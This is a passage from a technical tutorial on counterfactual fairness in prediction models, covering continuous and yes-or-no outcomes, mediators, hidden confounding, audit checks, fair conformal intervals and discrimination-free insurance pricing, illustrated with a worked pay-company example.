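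### Interactions with age

The second version comes from Colangelo and Lee (2020), in *Double Debiased Machine Learning Nonparametric Inference with Continuous Treatments*. They estimate the average outcome if everyone had a particular value a of a continuous variable such as age. Hardly anyone is exactly that age, so the correction uses people close to it:

g(a, X) + K(A − a) / f(a | X) × (Y − g(a, X)).

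K is a weight that shrinks as A gets further from a, and f(a | X) is the density of A at a among people with the same X. Repeating the calculation slightly above and below a gives the slope at that age. The outcome can depend on age, X and unobserved causes in any way, as long as age is as good as random given X.

This method needs more data. In a company of 5,000 people with ages spread evenly over 50 years, only about 200 are within a year of any given age. Colangelo and Lee mention that the method can also handle a continuous feature combined with a categorical one, but protecting sex as well as age would leave only about 100 people of each sex near that age. With the standard width for K, halving the error takes almost six times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

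The method also requires people near the chosen age at every value of X, which limits the choice of base case. Rehill's hiring simulation used an 18-year-old white man as its base case, which was harmless because his method assumes separability. With interactions, the analyst would have to estimate how an employer rewards 18-year-old graduates, of whom there are very few. Colangelo and Lee suggest restricting the analysis to people whose X occurs at all the ages under study. That makes sense for estimating an average effect, but a company has to make predictions for the excluded people too.

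### Yes-or-no outcomes

When the outcome is yes or no, the prediction is a probability, and corrections designed for numbers can push it below 0 or above 1. Nabi and Benkeser therefore also solve their problem for cross-entropy, a measure of error that heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. The solution resembles their formula for squared error:

Ŷ_fair = Ŷ₀ − θ × D × v / E[D² × v], where v = Ŷ_fair × (1 − Ŷ_fair).

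As before, θ is the forbidden effect and D is the gradient. The new factor v is largest at a probability of 50% and close to zero near 0% and 100%, so predictions near those extremes change little.

The analyst can't use this formula directly because Ŷ_fair appears on both sides. Nabi and Benkeser instead minimise the cross-entropy plus λ times the effect, where λ is a number called a multiplier. For a given λ, each person's prediction solves the quadratic equation

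λD × Ŷ² − (1 + λD) × Ŷ + Ŷ₀ = 0.

Exactly one of its two solutions lies between 0 and 1:

Ŷ = [1 + λD − √((1 + λD)² − 4λD × Ŷ₀)] / (2λD).

(The paper's formula has a plus sign before the root for people with A = 0, which gives a number outside that range.) At λ = 0 the predictions are unconstrained. The analyst computes predictions for a series of λ values and stops where the effect reaches zero.

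Suppose the pay company predicts promotions. Half of each sex work at head office and half at a branch, and the company forbids the total effect of sex, which is 17 percentage points. The effect is 11.5 points at λ = 0.1, 5.8 at 0.2 and −0.3 at 0.3, so it reaches zero just below 0.3.

| | No constraint | Squared error | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, effect in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head office, men | 70% | 61.5% | 55.4% | 66.3% |
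| Head office, women | 40% | 48.5% | 54.6% | 43.7% |
| Branch, men | 6% | −2.5% | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| Branch, women | 2% | 10.5% | 4.6% | 5.7% |

The squared-error formula changes every prediction by 8.5 points, so men at the branch get a negative probability. It also leaves men 13 points ahead at head office and 13 points behind at the branch. Cross-entropy leaves a gap of less than one point at each site. These small gaps are partly luck, since the constraint still applies only to the average.

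The last column shows when the solution becomes linear again. If the analyst measures the forbidden effect in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no), the factor v cancels out and

Ŷ_fair = Ŷ₀ − λD.

λ still has no formula, so the analyst has to search for it within the range that keeps every prediction between 0 and 1. The simpler form gives a bad result in this example. Women's advantage at the branch offsets a gap of almost 23 points at head office, because a change of a few points alters the log-odds far more at the branch.

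The choice of scale also matters for fair tuning. Edström and colleagues constrain the log-odds because a yes-or-no cut-off has no usable derivative. If the log-odds don't change with A, neither does the probability, so the ban on direct effects carries over to probabilities, but the requirement for permitted paths does not. Suppose each prior offence adds 0.5 to everyone's log-odds of re-offending. That raises the risk by 12 points for someone at 50% but only 3 points for someone at 5%. If age shifts the log-odds, the effect of an offence in percentage points depends on age. A prediction can then satisfy both parities in log-odds even though no prediction can satisfy both in probabilities.

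### Sensitive features with causes of their own

Rehill's example of a caused sensitive feature is marital status, which is influenced by some ordinary features and influences others. He says the analyst should subtract its influence only from the features it affects, but he doesn't work out a procedure.

Let A now be 1 for married employees. Half the staff have a degree (Z = 1), and 75% of graduates are married, compared with 25% of the others. Experience is still M = 2A + U, and

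Y = 30 + 3M + 4A + 8Z + noise.

Rehill's standard procedure would predict education from marital status and subtract the predicted value from actual education. The outcome prediction becomes 30 + 3U + 8Z − 4A, so a married graduate gets 4 less than an unmarried graduate with the same U. Marriage didn't cause anyone to get a degree, so this subtraction creates a new disadvantage for married people.

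Instead, the analyst can leave education unchanged and predict experience and pay from marital status and education. The analyst then works out how much each prediction changes when marital status goes from the base case to the person's actual status, with education held fixed, and subtracts only that change from the person's actual experience and pay. This gives 30 + 3U + 8Z.

| Influence on pay | Size | In the fair prediction |
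|---|---|---|
| Marriage, directly | 4 | Removed |
| Marriage, through experience | 6 | Removed |
| Education, directly | 8 | Kept |
| Education, through marriage | 5 | Removed along with the effect of marriage |

Education stays fixed because a counterfactual changes only what comes after A in the causal diagram. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (2025) expresses this by replacing the original model with one in which the sensitive feature has no causes. Nabi and Benkeser's formula needs no change here because its gradient already uses the probability of A given A's causes.

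The fair prediction still leaves a gap of 4 between married and unmarried employees, because more of the married have degrees. *FairPFN* (2025) calls such spurious effects legally admissible. That seems right for education, but much less so for a cause like region of birth. Kusner and colleagues propose treating the causes of a sensitive feature as sensitive too. This makes sense for race, but here it would stop the company from paying more for degrees. If nobody recorded the cause, the data may only narrow the effects to a range, and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) offers an algorithm for finding it.

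### Recanting witnesses

Suppose again that the company permits the direct effect of experience on pay but forbids its effect through job grade. To separate the two effects, it would need to know both what a woman's experience is and what it would have been if she were a man. Statisticians call experience in this situation a "recanting witness", after a witness who changes their story. Nabi and Benkeser cite an earlier proof that data can then determine the effect only if the analyst adds assumptions.

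For example, let grade be G = M + V, where V is independent of everything else, and let pay be 30 + M × G. The calculation requires the average product of the experience a person would have as a man and the experience the same person would have as a woman. If ρ is the correlation between the two, the permitted effect is ρ − 1, which can be anything from −2 to 0, and ρ cannot be estimated from payroll data. If pay is instead 30 + 2M + G, there is no product to average, and the effect is 2 × 2 = 4 whatever ρ is.

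The company can avoid the problem by treating both paths the same way. It may also be able to predict fairly without measuring the effect. Edström and colleagues outline a proof that a fair predictor exists if the forbidden path contains a variable that isn't on the permitted path, such as grade. In the additive example, the analyst can replace grade with V, the part that experience doesn't explain, and predict 30 + 2M + V. Their criterion compares slopes at given inputs, so the analyst never needs to know the same person's experience at two values.

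### Hidden witnesses

In *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, Wu, Bai and Cui (2026) study an unrecorded recanting witness, a mediator that influences both a second mediator and the outcome. They estimate the effect that runs from A directly to the second mediator and then to the outcome, and they believe they are the first to solve this problem.

Suppose the hidden mediator is skill, which averages 0 among women. Men get a grade one point higher than equally skilled women, and pay is 30 + 2 × skill + 5 × grade, so the effect to find is 5. The method requires two recorded stand-ins for skill, such as an anonymous work test and a rating by colleagues. Sex may bias the rating, but the rating must not influence grade or pay. The test may influence pay but not grade, and sex may affect the test only through skill.

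An ordinary regression of pay on test score and grade would give the wrong weights, because the test measures skill with error. Wu and colleagues instead look for a "bridge function" of test score and grade whose average among women equals their average pay at every combination of rating and grade. Here that function is 30 + 2 × test + 5 × grade. They then look for a second function, of test score alone, whose average among men equals the first function's average among men at every rating. This second function is 35 + 7 × test, and its average over women's test scores is 35. Women actually earn 30 on average, so the effect is 5.

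Wu and colleagues also derive two other ways to estimate the effect, both using weights, and combine all three in an estimator that is correct in large samples if the models for any one of them are correct. But nobody can check whether the stand-ins meet the conditions, because skill is hidden. Each stand-in must also take enough different values, generally at least five if skill has five levels. The method covers only a binary A, and it estimates an effect on actual pay. To remove that effect from predictions with Nabi and Benkeser's approach, someone would still have to derive the matching gradient.

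### Features that change over time

Even a fixed sensitive feature can have effects that build up. Suppose new employees start with no experience score, and each year

M_t = 0.5 × M_{t−1} + A + U_t,

with A = 1 for men again. Men are ahead by 1 after one year, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three, and the gap approaches 2. An analyst who estimates a gap of 2 from long-serving staff and subtracts it from everyone will overcorrect the scores of first-year men by 1.

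*Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (2025) handles this for systems that make a series of decisions. It reconstructs each person's counterfactual features one step at a time, using the observed features and the stored counterfactual from the previous step. In the example, the analyst would estimate U_t for each year and calculate what the score would have been with A = 0 throughout. The paper measures unfairness as the share of decisions, averaged over time points, that would differ if only the sensitive feature were different. If the feature has more than two values, the measure is the largest share for any pair of values. A regression could use the same reconstructed features, but the paper deals with choosing actions.

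Marital status can also change over time. A promotion may make marriage more likely, and marriage may then affect working hours and the next promotion. The analyst can't separate cause from effect using a single column for marital status, so dated records are needed.

In *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments*, Ou, He and Nabi (2026) treat the value of A at each date as a separate variable and allow any number of mediators between consecutive dates. They used the method to study how sustained smoking affects blood pressure through body mass index, which was measured repeatedly, and released an R package, flexPaths.

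Recanting witnesses can also appear over time. Working hours in the first year can affect pay directly and through hours in the second year. If the company allows first-year marital status to affect pay along one of these routes but not the other, first-year hours become a recanting witness. Ou and colleagues show that this conflict arises separately for the value of A in each year, so the company can still apply different rules to first-year and second-year marital status.

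One part of Ou and colleagues' work could already help with fair regression. Nabi and Benkeser's gradient for a direct effect compares how common a person's experience is among women and among men. This comparison is hard to estimate when there are many continuous mediators. Ou and colleagues use Bayes' rule to replace such comparisons with the probability of each history of A given the mediators, which an ordinary classification model can estimate.

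Sparse data remain a serious obstacle, because the method needs enough people with each history that the chosen effect involves. Ten annual records of marital status allow 1,024 different histories, but a person who starts out single and marries at most once, without divorcing, can have only 11 of them. The method also estimates effects, not fair predictions, and so far only for values of A that are 0 or 1 at each date.

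## Checking a fitted model when counterfactuals cannot be observed

An analyst can check an ordinary regression by comparing its predictions with the actual pay of people left out of the fitting. The analyst can check counterfactual fairness only indirectly, because payroll data don't include what a woman would have earned as a man. The checks that take the least work should come first, since a model that fails them doesn't need the rest.

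### Group averages and distributions

The first check compares the groups' average predictions, then their whole distributions. A simple way to compare distributions is to find the cut-off where the share of predictions above it differs most between groups. In the pay company, with A = 1 for men, this gap is largest for the unaware rule 31 + 4M at a cut-off of 35. The rule predicts more than 35 for 84% of men and 16% of women.

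Berarducci and colleagues use a similar sweep for causal effects, splitting a numerical outcome at one threshold after another. With weekly working hours in the Adult data as the outcome, they found that the effect of gender was especially pronounced around 40 hours, the threshold for full-time work. A single average would obscure this pattern. Averaging over groups can also hide large differences. For six pairs of racial categories, they found total effects on income between −12.6 and +9.5 percentage points, but the simple average was 0.6.

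A difference in predictions between groups can disprove a causal model. Kusner and colleagues show that if the features and A determine U exactly, and the prediction uses only U, then the model's assumptions imply demographic parity. So if the prediction 30 + 3U has different distributions for men and women, at least one of those assumptions is wrong. Their result doesn't cover cases where U is a hidden ability that the analyst can only estimate with uncertainty.

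Equal averages are weak evidence when using Rehill's method, because subtracting group averages produces them whether or not the causal model is true. The spread of the residuals is a better test. If the company permits the path through experience, a gap of zero would be a failure.

### Why passing a group check is not enough

Suppose the company predicts 35 + 3U for women and 35 − 3U for men. Both groups have the same average and spread, and every cut-off selects equal shares of each. But someone with U = 1 gets 38 as a woman and 32 as a man, a difference that no group check can detect, however large the company is.

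Failing a group check is more informative than passing one. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* shows that, for a model without confounding, failing a valid test of parity also means failing counterfactual fairness. Passing the test does not prove that the model is counterfactually fair, as *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* argues against Rosenblatt and Witter.

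### Simulated people with known counterfactuals

The second check uses simulated data. The analyst writes down equations, draws values of U, and generates each person twice, once with A = 0 and once with A = 1. The analyst then runs the whole procedure on one version of each person and compares the two predictions. The comparison has to be made person by person because individual errors can cancel out in an average. In Rehill's hiring simulation, for example, the average error was close to zero, but individual errors were often several points.

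A simulation can show whether the code works and whether the method recovers fair predictions when its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for the real staff. Breaking the assumptions one at a time is more informative. For example, if men's experience is 2 + 2U instead of 2 + U, talent has twice the effect on it. Rehill's rule, 30 + 3 × residual, then gives a person with U = 1 a prediction of 36 as a man and 33 as a woman, even though the two groups' average predictions are still equal.

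### Distance between groups at equal ability

A third check, which can be done on real data, compares predictions for men and women with the same estimated ability U. It uses the unfairness measure from *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, which is the average squared distance between each group's predictions and the distribution the groups would share under a fair rule. To estimate it, the analyst chooses a series of ability levels, computes the measure among people within a small window around each level, and averages the results.

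Here is how four rules score in the pay company:

| Prediction | Gap in averages | Largest gap at any cut-off | Squared distance at equal U | Average change if A were different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 + 4M | 8 | 68 points | 16 | 8 |
| 32 + 3M | 6 | 68 points | 9 | 6 |
| 35 + 3U for women, 35 − 3U for men | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4.8 |
| 35 + 3U | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third rule passes both group checks, but at equal ability it scores as badly as 32 + 3M.

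This check has its own limitations. The average must leave out any window without enough people from both groups, so the score doesn't cover abilities that are rare in one group. The check also compares distributions, so a rule passes if it only reshuffles predictions among people of equal ability when A changes. Finally, the check relies on the estimate of U, and errors in that estimate may make the score look better.

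### Bootstrap intervals

All these scores vary by chance. In a bootstrap, the analyst repeats the whole analysis, including the nuisance models and the estimate of ability, on random resamples of the staff. A few hundred repetitions give an interval for each score. Generali Lince and colleagues instead reshuffled their data into training and test sets 30 times and reported 99% intervals, which show how much a result depends on the split. These intervals probably understate the uncertainty about a new population because the splits reuse the same people.

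Squared distances can't be negative, so chance differences between groups make them positive on average. Suppose a window contains five men and five women, whose predictions vary with a standard deviation of 3. Even under a perfectly fair rule, the squared gap between their averages will be 9/5 + 9/5 = 3.6 on average. An interval that excludes zero therefore doesn't prove unfairness. To test for it, the analyst can shuffle the labels "man" and "woman" within each window many times, recompute the score each time, and see whether the real score is unusually high by comparison.

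A bootstrap can't detect a wrong causal diagram. In the company where birthplace shapes both religion and experience, more data would narrow the interval around an estimated effect of religion on pay of 10, although the true effect is 4. The remaining checks therefore vary the causal assumptions.

### Hidden confounding: the first method

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to overturn a conclusion. It goes back at least to the statistician Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, brought it to counterfactual fairness, using law students' earlier grades and LSAT scores. Their procedure has four steps:

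1. Fit the equations for grades and LSAT as if their error terms were independent, and train a fair predictor on the residuals.
2. Fit the equations again, assuming that the error terms have a correlation of p.
3. Use the second set of equations to generate each student's features under a different race.
4. Put these features through the first model and record the squared change in the prediction.

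Repeating this for many values of p gives a curve of unfairness against confounding. An analyst can also start with an unacceptable level of unfairness, find the smallest p that would produce it, and ask experts whether that p is plausible.

With more than two features, the worst case may not have every correlation at its limit, so Kilbertus and colleagues use an optimiser to search for it. They tried this on a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, predicting health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation. In both data sets, the fair model's unfairness stayed below that of an unconstrained model and an unaware one. However, they scored those two models by their distance from the fair model's predictions, rather than by how much their predictions changed with race, so the scores are not directly comparable.

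Confounding between features may also matter less than the method implies. Suppose job grade is M + V, and unrecorded motivation gives U and V (both with variance 1) a correlation of 0.5. A regression of grade on experience and sex gives 1.5M − A, so both coefficients are wrong. But the residual is V − 0.5U, which would be the same whether the person were a man or a woman, so a rule based on residuals remains counterfactually fair. The wrong coefficients are a problem when the company wants to separate one path from another. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that an early jump in their law school curve came from a slightly misspecified model.

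### Hidden confounding: bounds on each path

The birthplace problem differs because the hidden cause affects A itself. In *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) allow for hidden causes that A shares with the outcome, the mediators or the recorded confounders. They compute bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects, then train a neural network to keep those bounds close to zero.

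A number Γ, at least 1, sets the assumed strength of confounding. Let H be the hidden cause and p the share of people who have A = a, among people with the same recorded confounders. The assumption is

1 / [(1 − Γ)p + Γ] ≤ P(H | A = a) / P(H | A set to a) ≤ 1 / [(1 − 1/Γ)p + 1/Γ].

At Γ = 1, both limits are 1 and there is no hidden confounding. At Γ = 2 and p = 1/2, the limits are 2/3 and 4/3. Learning H could then change the odds that someone has A = 1 from even to at most two to one in either direction.

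To turn Γ into bounds, Schröder and colleagues rewrite each effect in terms of quantities that involve only one change to A, then find the worst case for each quantity by reweighting the data. For Γ = 2 and p = 1/2, the highest possible average experience under A = a comes from giving the lower two thirds of that group a weight of 0.75 and the top third a weight of 1.5. In the pay company, this raises the average by 0.27. Giving the bottom third a weight of 1.5 and the rest 0.75 lowers it by the same amount. The effect of A on experience, which appears to be 2, could then be anything from 1.45 to 2.55.

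For the rule 32 + 3M, the bounds on the indirect effect are as follows:

| Γ | Indirect effect on the prediction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 4.4 to 7.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 to 9.6 |
| 10 | 1.1 to 10.9 |
| 21 | 0 to 12 |

A hidden cause would need a Γ of about 21 to explain away the whole effect, and most causes are far weaker. But in the confounded company, birthplace completely determines religion, so no finite Γ describes its influence. An analyst who chose Γ = 2 there would report bounds that exclude the true effect of zero. The bounds are therefore reliable only if Γ is well chosen. To help choose it, the analyst can calculate how far a recorded confounder shifts the odds and ask whether an unrecorded one could plausibly be several times stronger.

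During training, the network minimises prediction error while keeping the worse end of each bound within a limit that the user sets. Since the analyst knows the prediction's formula, only the mediator's distribution needs bounds. Schröder and colleagues compared this network with a standard one and with a fair one that ignores hidden confounding. In one set of synthetic data, with a hidden cause of A and the outcome, the average bounds over five runs were:

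| Model | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Fair, ignoring hidden causes | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Fair, allowing for hidden causes | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement in the indirect effect came from imposing fairness, not from allowing for hidden causes. Allowing for hidden causes mattered more for the direct effect, but the second model's direct effect had a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs, so five runs are weak evidence. The data were also very simple, with one binary variable of each kind. In these simulations, the bounds contained the true effects whenever Γ was large enough, while estimates that ignored hidden causes missed them.

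The real-world test used a survey of American prison inmates. A standard model predicted much longer sentences for non-white drug offenders than for white ones, while the robust model predicted similar sentences for both. This result has the usual limits of a group comparison. The test also left out the fair model that ignores hidden confounding, so it is hard to tell what accounting for confounding contributed.

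An auditor can use such bounds to establish that a model is unfair if the smallest plausible effect exceeds the legal or ethical threshold. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) reports an audit in which the lower end of the 95% interval was still about 0.21 under the strongest confounding considered, against a threshold of 0.05. Establishing that a model is fair is much harder, because even the largest plausible effect has to be small. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) warns that unrealistic assumptions can make a sensitivity analysis falsely reassuring. It recommends starting with few assumptions and adding others one by one, so that the analyst can see which assumption produces the result.

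### When the diagram is uncertain

Sensitivity analysis usually takes the arrows as given and adds hidden causes. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, do the reverse, assuming no hidden causes and letting the arrows vary. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ diagrams, so nobody can go through them by hand. Their method works as follows:

1. The analyst states what is known, for example that nothing on the payroll causes a person's sex.
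2. An algorithm searches for the diagrams that best fit a bootstrap sample and obey these restrictions. Where the data can't settle the direction of an arrow, the method keeps every version.
3. After many bootstrap samples, the method fits linear equations to each diagram and generates everyone's counterfactual features.
4. It runs the audited model on these features and reports how the results vary across diagrams.

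It also computes an entropy score for the collection of diagrams. The score is 0 if every arrow appears in either all of the diagrams or none of them, and 1 if every arrow appears in half of them.

Suppose an auditor of the prediction rule 31 + 4M has data only on A and M. The diagrams A → M and M → A fit the data equally well, but changing A changes the prediction by 8 under the first and by 0 under the second. If the two diagrams are equally likely, the entropy over them is 1 bit and the average change is 4, which is wrong under both. Once the auditor rules out all causes of A, only A → M remains, so the change is 8.

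Valério and colleagues audit classifiers, so they count people whose classification would switch. For the pay company, with a cut-off of 40, the equivalent is the share of rejected women whom the rule would have shortlisted as men, which is 39%. In their synthetic data, the corresponding figure for a logistic regression depended heavily on the restrictions:

| Restriction | Average share that would switch | 95% interval across diagrams |
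|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0 to 60% |
| A comes before the other features | 58% | 50 to 67% |
| No arrow from A to the first feature | 0.4% | 0 to 7% |

The last two intervals are fairly narrow but contradict each other. A narrow interval means the diagrams agree, and a wrong restriction can make them agree just as well as a right one.

For the COMPAS data, they trained three classifiers without race. They considered only causal diagrams in which race, age and sex come before all other variables, which left 352. Among white defendants predicted not to re-offend, between 27% and 42%, depending on the classifier, would have received the opposite prediction had they been Black. For one classifier, the interval ran from 28.8% to 28.8%. It reflects only how much the estimate varied between diagrams and leaves out sampling error, which would be at least 2.5 percentage points either way with at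 most 1,230 test defendants.

In the Adult data, the audit found no clear discrimination when the algorithm could choose any diagram. When gender, age, race and native country had to precede the other variables, it found unfairness against women with confidence. The restricted diagram is far more plausible, since occupation doesn't cause a person's sex. Low entropy doesn't show that a diagram is correct, because entropy rose from 0.50 to 0.67 when the restriction ruled out unrealistic arrows that had been given high confidence.

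The assumption of no hidden causes seriously limits the method. In the company with the unrecorded birthplace, the method would infer an arrow from religion to experience, with an entropy of zero, and report a change of 8, although the true change is 0.

### When estimated ability still contains A

Methods that compare people of equal ability depend on an estimate of U. Generali Lince and colleagues degraded this estimate in two ways. Adding random noise unrelated to A raised unfairness only slightly, and it stayed below 0.05. Mixing in some of the biased feature raised unfairness in proportion to the amount added, until the corrected predictions were as unfair as the uncorrected ones.

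The pay company shows why the second error is worse. Suppose the estimate of ability is three quarters U and one quarter experience:

Û = 0.75U + 0.25M = U + 0.5A.

A woman with Û = 1 has a true U of 1, while a man with the same Û has a true U of 0.5. The unconstrained model predicts 33 for the woman and 41.5 for the man. Rank matching would average these and give both 37.25, so an audit that compares people with equal estimated ability finds no unfairness. But a man whose true U is 1 has Û = 1.5 and gets 38.75, which is 1.5 more than the equally able woman gets.

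The earlier group check would detect this, since men's predictions average 35.75 and women's 34.25. If the estimate were entirely experience, the procedure would produce 32 + 3M, and its audit would still show perfect fairness.

Removing the leak can increase the model's error. On American crime data, Generali Lince and colleagues estimated the latent variable with an autoencoder, and their correction left 6.5% of the original unfairness at equal "ability" and 14.7% of the overall unfairness. When they penalised the autoencoder for group differences, the remaining unfairness fell to 0.1% or less, but the error rose from 1.11 to 1.32 times that of the unconstrained model. Such a penalty makes Û independent of A, but it doesn't establish that Û measures ability, or that the same person would have the same Û in another group.

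### Prediction intervals that do not depend on A

A company may want a pay range instead of a single figure, and split conformal prediction can produce one from any fitted model. The analyst sets some employees aside, calculates the gap between each one's actual and predicted pay, and finds the amount that 90% of these gaps don't exceed. The range for a new person extends that amount above and below their predicted pay. It contains their actual pay at least 90% of the time, provided they come from the same population.

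These ranges can still depend on A. Suppose the noise in pay at the pay company has a standard deviation of 2. The full model then gives a woman with U = 0 a range of 26.7 to 33.3, and would give the same person 36.7 to 43.3 as a man. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* instead measures how far each possible salary is from the person's prediction as a woman and from their prediction as a man, and averages the two distances. Calibration then proceeds as before. This person's range becomes 27.4 to 42.6, whatever their sex.

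The fair range is more than twice as wide because it has to cover pay under both values of A. The analyst can also use the smaller of the two distances, which gives the two original ranges, 26.7 to 33.3 and 36.7 to 43.3, with a gap between them.

The experiments aimed for 90% coverage. Disparity is the share of a person's two ranges, taken together, that the ranges don't have in common.

| Method | Synthetic: coverage | Synthetic: width | Synthetic: disparity | Law school: coverage | Law school: width | Law school: disparity |
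|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 90.1% | 2.03 | 0.71 | 89.8% | 2.85 | 0.41 |
| Both ranges combined | 94.4% | 3.25 | 0 | 94.4% | 3.57 | 0 |
| Prediction from U alone | 90.1% | 3.45 | 0 | 89.8% | 2.97 | 0 |
| Averaged distances | 89.9% | 2.97 | 0 | 90.0% | 3.11 | 0 |

For law students, predicting from U gave slightly narrower ranges than averaging distances did. The main advantage of averaging distances is that the company can keep its existing model, but that model's point predictions remain unfair. Changing a law student's race still moved the point prediction by 0.72 on average, and an employer or school that sees both the range and the point prediction can keep using the unfair one.

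The zeros in the table depend on the counterfactuals being correct and on U being exactly recoverable from the features and A. With noise in the counterfactuals, disparity rose to 0.12 in the synthetic data and 0.03 for the law students, still far below the ordinary method's disparity. The coverage guarantee is an average over everyone, so a method could cover 95% of men and 85% of women and still meet it. The analyst should therefore check coverage in each group.

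### Automated reports

Berarducci and colleagues built FairMind, a tool for people who don't want to do this analysis themselves. The user uploads data and names the outcome, the sensitive feature, the confounders and the mediators. FairMind computes the total, direct, indirect and spurious effects with fixed formulas, and a language model turns the numbers into a written report. The prompt sets the report's order and includes an instruction to use only the numbers supplied.

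The FairMind paper compares its method, which keeps the calculation separate from the language model, with giving a language model the raw data on 395 students. The language model alone miscalculated the total effect of gender on passing and drew a wrong conclusion about study time, the mediator. It also used 15,150 tokens (the units of text such models process), compared with 5,673 for FairMind. Newer language models may well get the arithmetic right, but with a separate calculation, personal records still need not leave the company.

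A fluent report can mislead readers when the causal labels are wrong. In the Adult data, switching to a different set of confounders and mediators reduced the estimated total effect of gender from most of the gap to almost nothing, yet the report would be worded just as confidently for either set. FairMind assumes no hidden confounders between the groups of variables. It also adds one to every count before estimating probabilities, which avoids division by zero but pulls the estimates towards uniformity when combinations of features are rare. The published examples give effects without intervals, so a reader can't tell whether a difference of half a percentage point is more than noise.

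A safer report would state who labelled the variables as confounders or mediators, repeat the calculation with the most disputed variable relabelled or left out, and give the range of results. Berarducci and colleagues suggest that later versions could make this distinction automatically. A search algorithm would then assign the labels, and Valério and colleagues found that the results of such algorithms depend on the restrictions they are given.

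### Signs of a badly specified model

A correction that barely increases the prediction error is suspect. In the pay company example, removing every effect of A while keeping the average adds 25 to the mean squared error. The correction with the leaky estimate Û adds only 18, because some influence of A is still in the predictions. With real data, nobody knows how much the error should rise, but if the groups differed widely before the correction and the error hardly changes, some of the difference probably remains.

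The analyst can also try to predict the sensitive features A from the estimated ability Û or the residuals. One can guess a person's sex from Û correctly 60% of the time, instead of the expected 50%. For age, a plot of the residuals may show a hump or a widening spread, which suggests that the equations lack a curve or an interaction.

Impossible counterfactuals are another warning sign. If the model subtracts 2 years of experience when it changes a man to a woman, a man with one year would have −1 as a woman, so A can't shift everyone's experience by the same amount. A diagram that requires female husbands also produces impossible counterfactuals. A few such cases may not affect the averages much, but they show where the model is extrapolating to people unlike any in the data.

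Some models' results change after adjustments that should hardly matter, such as a new random seed, slightly more assumed confounding, or a different but equally reasonable set of confounders. If a small group causes the instability, more data will help. If the result depends on whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator, the analyst needs to find out how that variable is determined, for instance from dated records or the managers who decide it.

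## Using the methods in insurance pricing and credit

Detecting unfairness in a model requires data on the sensitive feature A, and so does nearly every method of correcting it. Insurers and lenders are often not allowed to use such data, and some don't have any. For example, the EU's Gender Directive of 2004 prohibits insurers from using gender as a rating factor (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026, *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*).

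Companies can sometimes obtain A for training from a survey or an outside firm. Obtaining it for every new customer, as some methods require, is much harder.

| Method | A in training | A for each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting A | No | No |
| Discrimination-free price (below) | Yes | No |
| Ogura and Takeda's constrained regression | Yes | No |
| Fair tuning, with the direct effect at zero | Yes | Any value will do |
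| Rehill's residual method | Yes | Yes |
| Kusner and colleagues' levels 2 and 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Matching ranks between groups | Yes | Yes |
| Nabi and Benkeser's correction | Yes | Yes |

In the pay example, the counterfactually fair rule 30 + 3U equals 30 + 3M − 6A, so applying it requires knowing A. More generally, if a price depends only on experience and rises with it, the group with more experience will pay more on average. To close that gap, the company has to charge men and women with the same experience different prices, which for a European insurer would mean using sex as a rating factor.

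### The discrimination-free price

In 2022, Lindholm and colleagues proposed a price that needs A only in training. As Zhang and colleagues set it out, the insurer first fits a model μ(M, A) of expected claims, with A among the inputs. It then charges each customer the average of the model's predictions over all values of A:

h(M) = Σ μ(M, a) × P*(a).

The weights P*(a) are the same for every customer and are usually the groups' shares of the population. In the pay company example, averaging 30 + 3M and 34 + 3M with equal weights gives 32 + 3M. This is the earlier rule, which removes the direct effect and keeps the gap of 6 that comes through experience.

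Deleting A from the model also averages over A, but the weights depend on the customer's features. Someone with M = 2 has an 88% chance of having A = 1, so the best prediction from M alone adds 0.88 × 4 ≈ 3.5 to 30 + 3M. It adds 0.5 for someone with M = 0. The discrimination-free price adds 2 for both customers.

Zhang and colleagues simulate a health insurer for which smoking adds 100 to a customer's annual claims. Being a woman adds 120, or 320 between the ages of 20 and 40. Women make up 80% of the smokers but only 30% of the non-smokers. If the insurer leaves sex out of the model, it will charge a 30-year-old smoker 260 more than a non-smoker of the same age, because the model partly uses smoking as a proxy for sex. The discrimination-free price is only 100 higher for the smoker, the amount that smoking itself adds to claims.

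Women still pay about 42 more than men on average under that price, because 53% of women smoke and only 11% of men do. Zhang and colleagues describe the price as removing both the direct and the indirect effects of A. This is true only if "indirect" refers to using smoking as a proxy for sex. If sex influences smoking, its effect on claims through smoking remains in the price.

The formula also has a causal interpretation. If A is the only common cause of M and Y, h(M) is the average outcome we would see if we set everyone's experience to M. Each additional point of experience then changes the price by its causal effect on the outcome. This condition holds for the company in the original pay example. The formula also gives the right answer for the company where birthplace affects both religion and experience, because birthplace affects pay only through those two.

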